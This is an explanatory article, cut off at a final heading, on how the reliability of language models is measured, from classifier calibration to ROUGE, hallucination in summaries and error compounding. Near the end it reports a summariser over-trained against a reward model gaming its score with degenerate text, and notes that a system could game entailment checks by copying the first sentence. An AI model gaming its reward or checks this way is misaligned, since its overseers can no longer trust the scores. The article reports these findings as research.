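# Measuring the Reliability of Language Models That Write: Summarisation, Dialogue and Code Generation

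## From class labels to generated text

A language model is a computer program, trained on large collections of writing, that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. People use language models to summarise documents, answer questions, hold conversations and write software. The reliability of such a system is how far people can trust its outputs, which depends on how often they are right, how consistent they are from one run to the next, and whether the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

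Many of the tools for measuring reliability come from work on classifiers, an older and simpler kind of system. A classifier returns a class label chosen from a fixed list of mutually exclusive options. A spam filter, for instance, returns either "spam" or "not spam". Because the list was short and usually only one answer was right, researchers could state quite precisely how far to trust an output, and by about 2017 they had a working set of measurements.

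### How a classifier arrives at a probability

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. A neural network turns the sentence into two numbers, one for each label. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

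$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, and $K$ is the number of labels. If the logit for "positive" is 2 and the logit for "negative" is 0, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The classifier returns "positive", and researchers treat the 88% as its confidence.

The exponential makes this confidence sensitive to changes in the logits. Raising the logit for "positive" from 2 to 4 increases the probability from 88% to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many of the confident errors of neural networks to the exponential's fast growth.

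### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the classifier's label matches the label that human annotators gave. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) contains nine tests of English understanding. Its sentiment test, which is scored by accuracy, has 67,000 labelled sentences from film reviews for training and about 1,800 for testing. Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. In the GLUE test for whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases, 68% of the pairs are, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 68%. For that test, Wang and colleagues also reported F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases that the program finds.

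An accuracy of 90% tells a user nothing about which outputs belong to the other 10%. Confidence could help here, provided the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

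for every confidence level $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of all the predictions a classifier makes at 80% confidence, in other words, 80% should be right.

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite test set, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Take a bin with ten predictions, each at 90% confidence, of which seven are right. Average confidence is 90%, accuracy is 70%, and the gap is 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

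$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. If the test set has 100 predictions and the other ninety sit in bins with gaps of 2 points, the error is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 points.

Guo and colleagues measured networks typical of 2017 and found most of them overconfident. On a test with 100 image categories, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design, even though the larger network was more accurate. They suggested, with some caution about cause and effect, that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to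 27% while calibration got worse.

A simple repair, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the 88% in the film-review example drops to 73%. Developers choose $T$ using a separate tuning set of labelled examples. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, so accuracy stays the same. For a sentiment classifier, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 6.63% to 1.84%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, later proved that no other linear adjustment of the logits always preserves the predicted label. They also warned that if the classifier gets every tuning example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction. This usually means the tuning set was too small.

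A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. If half the sentences in a test are positive and half are negative, a classifier that gives every sentence a 50% probability of being positive has no calibration error, but it cannot tell positive sentences from negative ones. An evaluation therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as calibration.

### Withholding labels and spotting unfamiliar inputs

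In selective prediction, a classifier returns a label only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise it abstains or hands the case to a person. Chow studied this option as early as 1957, as Geifman and El-Yaniv note in *SelectiveNet* (2019). Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a sentiment classifier would mislabel 12 of 100 reviews, but with a threshold it abstains on 30, including 9 of those 12. Coverage is then 70%, and selective risk is 3 in 70, or about 4%.

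In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user choose an acceptable error rate. Their algorithm searches a labelled sample for a confidence threshold that keeps the true error below that rate with 99.9% probability, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below the threshold. They tested it on a ten-category image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With the acceptable error rate set to 1%, the classifier answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method only needs confidence scores that tend to rank right answers above wrong ones, so a poorly calibrated classifier can still be good at abstaining.

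The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the labelled sample. A film-review classifier given a toaster review will still return "positive" or "negative". Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low value of the highest class probability as a warning sign, and tested this on a sentiment classifier trained on amateur film reviews. On product reviews, the classifier's highest probability averaged only 62%. In a random pair of one film review and one product review, the film review got the higher value 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score was less good at separating the classifier's right answers from its errors (82% on the same measure), and it still averaged 74% on the reviews the classifier got wrong.

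So the ranking carried information even where the numbers themselves were misleading, though it did not always carry much. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, and a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text could barely distinguish blog posts from news (61%). Even so, better detectors were slow to appear. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the highest class probability as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat.

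### From a label layer to labels as text

All of this takes the fixed list for granted. Between 2018 and 2020 language models gradually dispensed with it.

Pretrained language models first made classifiers much better. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented an encoder, a network that converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) that capture each word in its context. They first trained it on unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) so that the network learned to fill the gaps from the text on both sides. To make a classifier, they added a single layer on top, with one row of weights for each label, and a softmax. The larger BERT had 340 million parameters, and since its vectors have 1,024 entries, a two-label task such as sentiment added only 2,048 more. They then adjusted the whole network on labelled examples, a step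 called fine-tuning, which took at most an hour on a single Google TPU, a specialised processor.

BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, where OpenAI's first GPT model had scored 72.8, and it labelled 94.9% of the film-review sentences correctly. The way reliability was measured had changed very little. Eight of the nine GLUE tasks require a class label from a short list, and the ninth requires a similarity score. Each task had its own fine-tuned copy of BERT. This design could not write text such as a summary, because an encoder of this kind gives only one prediction per token or one per input.

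*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, a model that took text as input and produced text as output for every task. A short prefix named the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learned to write "Das ist gut." For sentiment classification, as *mT5* (2020) describes, T5 wrote the word "positive" or "negative" where an ordinary classifier would have returned a class number. Similarity scores from 1 to 5 were rounded to the nearest 0.2 and written as strings such as "2.6", which turned a regression problem into a choice among 21 strings.

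A model that generates class labels as text can also generate text that isn't a valid label. T5's developers gave the example of a model that answers "hamburger" in a task whose only valid labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". They counted any such answer as wrong and reported that none of their trained models had ever produced one. However, *EncT5* (2021), which proposed a way to fine-tune T5 without step-by-step generation, noted that converting labels into tokens can sometimes produce illegal labels.

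### Predicting the next token

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had no list of tasks at all. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose only training objective was to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wrote the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

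$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The network computes that probability with a softmax, as a sentiment classifier does, but over 50,257 tokens instead of two labels. A language model is therefore a classifier that runs repeatedly. At each step, it takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and adds one token to the end.

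A decoding method chooses the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which makes the output repeatable in principle. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. One compromise is top-$k$ sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens.

Text generators also use a temperature, but users mostly set it by hand in the hope of more or less varied writing, whereas developers fit a classifier's temperature to labelled data. Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The most likely token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Mattei and Loureiro showed that a higher temperature always spreads a single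 softmax more widely (apart from exact ties), but they challenged the common belief that it must also make a language model's texts more diverse. A text is the result of many draws, each of which changes the probabilities for the next.

Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, "Generating a response is simulating an outcome." On this view, a generated text is one random draw from the many texts the model could have produced. OpenAI had already seen this variation with GPT-2, which took a few tries to produce a good sample. Even on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, only about half of the samples were reasonable.

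### Tasks from a prompt

GPT-2 could only continue text, so its developers had it perform tasks by giving it text whose natural continuation was the answer. To obtain a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, let the model write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. The results looked like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. They averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the best system of the time scored 32.8. Without the "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0.

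The results were different for short factual questions. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of them correctly, but it was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident, and Radford and colleagues judged its probabilities well calibrated. It gave a probability of 83.4% to "Charles Darwin" as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, and 59.2% to "California" as the largest American state by area, which was wrong. A text generator's answer of a word or two can behave much like a class label, and the older measurements still work on it. Even for these short answers, good calibration may not last. Mattei and Loureiro, citing work from 2025, report that language models are fairly well calibrated after this first stage of training, but that later reinforcement learning and having the model write out its reasoning before it answers both damage calibration.

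Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, on the same principle and tested it without fine-tuning. The prompt held only an instruction in the zero-shot setting. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting typically added 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which beat fine-tuned systems that also had no documents to consult. It did poorly on some other tests, including a hard one on whether one sentence follows from another. But GPT-3 made prompting practical, because a user could now describe a new task in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples for fine-tuning.

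When a model writes text instead of choosing a class label, a request can have more than one correct answer. Brown and colleagues mention in passing that a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" does not settle what the table should contain or how it should look. Two people could write quite different tables and both be right.

Between 2020 and 2022, language models came to normally produce what researchers call open-ended output, meaning generated text or code for which many different answers can be acceptable. Summarisation systems condensed articles in new sentences, Google's LaMDA held conversations, and OpenAI's Codex wrote programs from descriptions in English. Baan and colleagues compare three systems that must represent uncertainty. The first predicts the roll of a die, which has six possible outcomes. The second matches names to Wikipedia entries, so its list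 of possible outcomes is long but finite. The third writes answers to questions. Since nobody can list all the valid English sentences, its set of outcomes has to be all possible strings, most of which are meaningless.

By late 2026 the strongest language models work as agents that run programs, use the results and continue over many steps. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI.

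## Why the measures built for class labels fail on generated text

Accuracy, calibration error and selective risk all depend on comparing the system's output with the correct label and recording a match or a miss. That comparison is much harder with a summary, a reply or a program, for several reasons.

### More than one right answer

Class labels exclude one another, but a sentence usually means the same thing as many other sentences, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar observed in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. A grading program that accepts only the exact answer "Paris" would put the model's accuracy at 50%, although 90% of its answers are right.

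Measures of confidence fail in the same way. The model gives the string "Paris" a probability of 50% but the meaning 90%, so a calibration check on strings would count a confident answer as doubtful. Entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes, is 0.94 for the three strings and 0.33 for the two meanings. Kuhn and colleagues based their semantic entropy method on this difference.

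*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading a response $R$ to a question $Q$ as deciding whether $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$, where $\mathcal{A}_Q$ is the set of correct answers. If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. A mathematical answer may have infinitely many equivalent forms, but a grader can often recognise them using rules of algebra. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can list the set efficiently.

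Measuring accuracy requires a rule for what counts as the same answer, and the choice of rule changes the score. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, argue that the analyst has to state this rule. "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" are the same answer if only the meaning matters, but different answers if the spelling does. Other analysts might care whether two responses share a tone or follow the same logical steps.

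Classification has a milder version of this problem. Baan and colleagues note that annotators sometimes choose different but equally plausible labels for the same text. They expect much more variation in generation, where the tasks are less constrained.

### Probability shrinks with length

Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, it falls as the text grows. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.95. Ten tokens then have a joint probability of about 60%, and 100 tokens have

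$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. This is the probability of that exact string. It says nothing about whether the text is right, because most of the missing 99.4% may belong to other wordings of the same content. If a developer kept a classifier's rule and released only outputs with a probability above 80%, the system could never write more than four such tokens.

The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for both texts. (Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean.) Kuhn and colleagues point out that this averaging assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly true, but it is doubtful for trivia questions with short reference answers, where a long reply may itself be a sign of uncertainty.

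Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the model gives a single token in the same 100-token text, the year of an event, a probability of only 0.05, the mean falls from 0.95 to 0.92. A reader who relied on the mean would hardly notice, even though the year could well be wrong.

### Partly right, and good in different ways

Unlike a class label, a page of text can be mostly right. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. An evaluator could report 98% or 67% for the same system, depending on whether they score individual claims or whole summaries.

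The gap also depends on how errors cluster, so a score for individual claims doesn't determine how many whole texts a user can rely on. As many as 98% of summaries could be free of errors if all the false claims fall in the same few summaries, but only 60% are if no summary has more than one false claim.

Partial answers are common. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tests how well models understand long recordings and scores their written answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. About 39% of the answers it examined fell between its limits for a clear pass and a clear fail. An evaluator who had to label each of these right or wrong would have to choose an arbitrary cutoff.

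Quality also has several dimensions. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, imagines a request for a summary in three bullet points. One response is accurate but omits the main limitation, another covers everything but uses five bullets, and a third is clear and concise but gets a number wrong. Which is best depends on the reader's needs, and improving one quality can damage another. For example, adding caveats makes a summary more complete but also longer. An average can hide a serious failure. Marks of 5 for style, 5 for coverage and 2 for accuracy average 4, the same as three marks of 4, yet most people would not want to rely on the first summary. Raschka prefers to score each criterion separately and to let some failures disqualify an output.

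### Establishing what is right

Labelling a film review as positive or negative takes seconds, and the label can be reused for every later classifier. But each new summary needs a new judgement, because no annotator has seen it before. For technical subjects the annotator may have to be an expert, which is expensive. Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on question answering partly because the truth is easier to establish there than for summaries.

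Judges are also fallible. Raschka notes that human reviewers can interpret criteria differently, miss errors in specialist material and prefer a familiar style. Even unbiased mistakes distort the result. If a judge misgrades one output in ten, a system that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time.

How much judges disagree depends on what they are judging. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) used two language models to grade free-form answers against known correct ones, and the two models agreed on 96.6% of cases. That is reassuring for short factual answers, but it doesn't show how often two readers would agree on whether a summary left out something important.

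A computer can check code and calculations without a human judge by running the output, but someone still has to supply the correct result. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) had models solve problems by writing programs and accepted answers within 5% of the key. An audit then flagged defective answer keys in 19 of the 67 problem templates. Removing those templates raised the models' measured accuracy by 6 to 18 points.

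### Must errors compound with length?

Some researchers have drawn a bolder conclusion from multiplying probabilities, namely that long outputs are almost bound to be wrong. Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta, set out the argument in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

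$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun adds on his slide, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." The formula resembles the earlier arithmetic, but $e$ is the probability of an error at each token rather than the model's uncertainty about the next token. $e$ can be far smaller than that uncertainty, because writing "It's Paris" instead of "Paris" lowers the probability of the string without being an error.

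If the formula holds, even a small error rate makes a long text unlikely to be correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700. Miranda also notes that the formula assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, called independence "a very strong assumption".

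The mathematics is correct, and part of it holds even without assuming independence. The chance that a text contains no error is always the chance that the first token is acceptable, times the chance that the second is acceptable given the first, and so on. The argument derives exponential decay from this by assuming that the later chances stay as low as the early ones, but they may rise. For example, once a summary has correctly named a company, writing the name again is easy.

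Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues develop this reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). They cite studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. But having few key tokens is not enough. A thousand tokens with a 1% error rate contain ten errors on average, and a perfect text is no more likely if those errors are concentrated in 90 key tokens. The reply works only if the error rate at key tokens is low enough, or if their number grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume slower growth but haven't fitted their model to data. In *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), the same group concedes that reliability remains hard where the number of difficult decisions grows with the task.

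Repair has a larger effect. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of the steps in a problem and, once off track, has a 20% chance of recovering at each step. The chance that it finishes on track then settles at about 95% as the number of steps grows. Miranda proposes a mathematical model of this kind for systems that use a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, but reports no test of it. Repair is less dependable without outside feedback. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error from locating and fixing it, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct. Repair also helps only if the final result is what counts. Readers of a published summary can still see a false sentence, even if a later one contradicts it.

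Experiments show that dependence between errors can also reduce reliability. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

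The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every previous answer, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the next answers became. This contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, but in a way that supports LeCun's pessimism. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. One of them, GPT-5, could correctly add 2,176 numbers in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Under the simple formula, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. The task is artificial and each sum has only one right answer, so these figures don't apply directly to writing a report.

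Data on longer tasks have been harder to interpret than they first appeared. An analysis by Gus Hamilton indicated that AI agents' failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord abandoned this hypothesis after Hamilton's analysis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

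Even that reading may be an artefact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. If half the tasks are of each kind, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would give 25% for the two-hour tasks, so the rate seems to decline although it never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curves of success against task length cannot rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises within tasks. In each of Zhao's four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the shorter and longer versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

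Length affects reliability, but $(1-e)^n$ predicts the size of the effect poorly. The error rate varies with the task, the text so far and the opportunities for repair, and it depends on what counts as failure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which argues formally that errors compound, accepts an output if it is within a set distance of the reference. For code, that distance can be the number of failed tests. Harmless differences in wording or layout therefore need not count against an output.

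### Turning the task back into classification

Generation can be treated as classification repeated for every token. An evaluator can take an existing text, hide the next token, and measure accuracy and calibration as before, and developers use such measures in training. But the "correct label" is whichever token the original writer used, so a model that prefers "film" is scored lower if the writer chose "movie". Predicting the next token well also doesn't guarantee that a whole answer is true. Raschka notes that two models can have similar perplexity and behave quite differently as assistants.

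Rewriting the task as a multiple-choice test gives each question one right option, so accuracy works again without an expensive judge. But because the right answer is now among the options, the test measures how well the model can tell answers apart rather than how well it can produce one.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a two-option test of truthfulness, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test with four options, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. These results show that a correct choice is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, although they don't prove that models answer by using clues in the options when they can see the question.

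On a set of mathematics problems, the same team compared multiple-choice marks with a rule-based check of a model's written answers. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When a second language model marked the written answers by comparing them with the reference, agreement with the rule-based check rose to 0.97. Most of the multiple-choice errors were false passes.

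Later tests found similar gaps outside text. Models in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) kept about half of their accuracy on video questions when they couldn't see the video. In *LongAudioSpan*, models averaged 53.8 out of 100 when they had to write answers to questions they had got right in multiple choice. Of the question-and-model pairs, 19% passed only in multiple choice and 6% only in writing. The smaller group includes cases from one summarisation question, where all five models wrote the right answer but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

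Multiple-choice options can give a model credit for a wrong calculation. On the environmental-science problems, a model would compute a value that was far off, find that it wasn't listed and select the nearest option. On problems with several parts, a single letter could earn full credit even though the model's program got one of the parts wrong. Multiple choice can also make abstaining look easier than it is. On heavily corrupted inputs, models in the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* scored 57% to 72% when they could abstain by picking a ready-made option, and 8% to 22% when they had to write a suitable refusal.

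Multiple choice can still be useful despite these problems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about the news to six chatbots, with and without options. Scores fell without the options, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the ranking of the six stayed the same. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings did change on their tests, so evaluators can't assume that rankings will hold. Better formats may also help. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answers to many questions and deletes some of the correct ones. The evaluator can then count, without a judge, how often a model answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains when it should answer.

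A multiple-choice test is a reasonable way to check whether a model can recognise a fact or compare candidate answers, but it cannot check the summary, reply or program that a user receives. The table gives examples of errors in each type of output.

| Problem | Summaries | Dialogue | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several outputs can be right | Two good summaries may share few words | Many different replies suit the same message | Two correct programs may have no line in common |
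| Probability shrinks with length | A full summary scores below a one-line one | "Yes" scores above a helpful explanation | Longer variable names can lower the score |
| Outputs can be partly right | One wrong figure among 20 true claims | A correct answer followed by an invented detail | A program that works except on an empty list |
| Qualities conflict | Coverage against brevity | Detail against a natural, short reply | Speed against readability |
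| The truth is costly to establish | Someone must check each claim against the document | Judges may need the whole conversation and may still disagree | Tests run cheaply but miss cases that nobody thought to include |

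## Judging summaries

Summaries should be easier to judge than most generated text, because a reader can check every statement against the source document. But checking is slow, so for many years researchers instead used programs to compare a system's summary with a reference, a summary of the same document written by a person.

### Counting shared words

The usual program was ROUGE, which also produced the low scores for GPT-2's summaries. It comes in several versions, which *ROUGE* (2004) introduced. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with its reference. Suppose the reference is "The council closed the library on Monday" and a system writes "The council opened the library on Monday". Six words match. Precision is the share of the system's words that match, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match. Researchers usually report F1, which combines the two:

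$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching words, $c$ is the length of the system's summary and $r$ is the length of the reference. The score is 12/14, or 86 on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. Four of the six pairs match, so the score is 67. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series has six words, so the score is 86 again.

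The system's sentence is false because the council closed the library. A true sentence, "Officials shut the town library this week", shares only "the" and "library" with the reference and scores 29.

Real systems made errors of this kind. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets the first name, the party and the outcome wrong. Its summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7, while the best system in the study averaged 38.4. The summary has 19 words and the reference 16, and eight match once the program reduces words to their stems, so the score is twice eight divided by 35, expressed as a percentage.

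ROUGE did give a higher score, 66.7, to an accurate summary of the same article. But a user who saw only the score of 45.7 would have had no reason to suspect that the summary was false.

### Content that the document does not support

Maynez and colleagues studied how often summaries contained hallucinations, which they defined as any stretch of text the document does not support. They distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information from the document. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, although the article presented him only as Goldsmith's likely rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the document doesn't contain, such as the name "Nigel".

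Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. The BBC's own summary correctly gave 2016 as the year of the election, though the article did not mention the year. A summary is faithful if the document supports everything in it, and a statement is factual if it is true of the world, so the added year is factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false if the document itself is wrong.

The researchers took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, one from each of four systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators checked each of the 2,500 summaries against its article. All three agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. Even for the best system, which was built on BERT, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

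The journalists' summaries did no better on this count, at 77%. The BBC journalists wrote them to introduce the articles, so the summaries often contained background that the articles left out. Systems that learned from these examples learned to add details too, but without a journalist's knowledge of the story. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true, and the annotators did not check them.

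All this describes systems from 2020 or earlier, and the 90% figure soon looked less general. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in summaries of articles from the same BBC collection, written by a newer model, BART. Of the 862 entities that BART had added from outside the article, 441 were true. For example, it correctly identified "Mr Juncker" as Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the European Commission. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries true or false. Their method counts a summary with one true addition and one false one as false, while counting entities separately gives one success and one failure.

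ROUGE was little help in finding hallucinations. Its rank correlation with the annotators' faithfulness judgements was at most 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. An entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43. When Maynez and colleagues used the classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, up from 26.9% for the best single system, while average ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They also pointed out that a system could easily cheat by always copying the document's first sentence, which would get excellent entailment scores because it follows from the document.

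### Learning from human preferences

Another response to ROUGE's weaknesses was to ask people which summaries they liked and train a model to predict their answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using Reddit posts that often included the poster's own short summary.

They began with a language model fine-tuned to imitate those summaries. Hired labellers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the team eventually released almost 65,000 such comparisons. The second step was to train a reward model, which reads a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts these numbers so that they predict the labellers' choices:

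$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

For example, if the first summary's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is 73%. In the third step, the summariser wrote new summaries, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to write more like those the reward model scored highly. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when the summariser drifted too far from the model it started as.

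Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the Reddit posters had written themselves in 61% of comparisons. For a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from the new models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter version by about five points, to roughly 65%.

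The study also showed that ROUGE became less reliable as summaries improved. When labellers compared two summaries from the imitation-trained models, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from the models trained on preferences, this fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while the larger reward model matched their choice 62% of the time. Even 62% is low, but labellers often disagree among themselves. On one set of news summaries, two labellers made the same choice only 67% of the time.

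Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of the reward model, relaxing the penalty for drift. At first labellers liked the summaries more. With further training the predicted reward kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually they tended to prefer summaries with lower predicted rewards. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained model began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a crude request to change some "policy". Its summaries of quite different posts used many of the same phrases.

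The reward model was trained on ordinary summaries, so it gave unreliable scores to the strange ones that further training produced. Training directly on ROUGE caused the same problem. A score can therefore be good enough for comparing existing summaries but still be a poor training target. It is also a single number for the whole text, so it doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

### Checking one claim at a time

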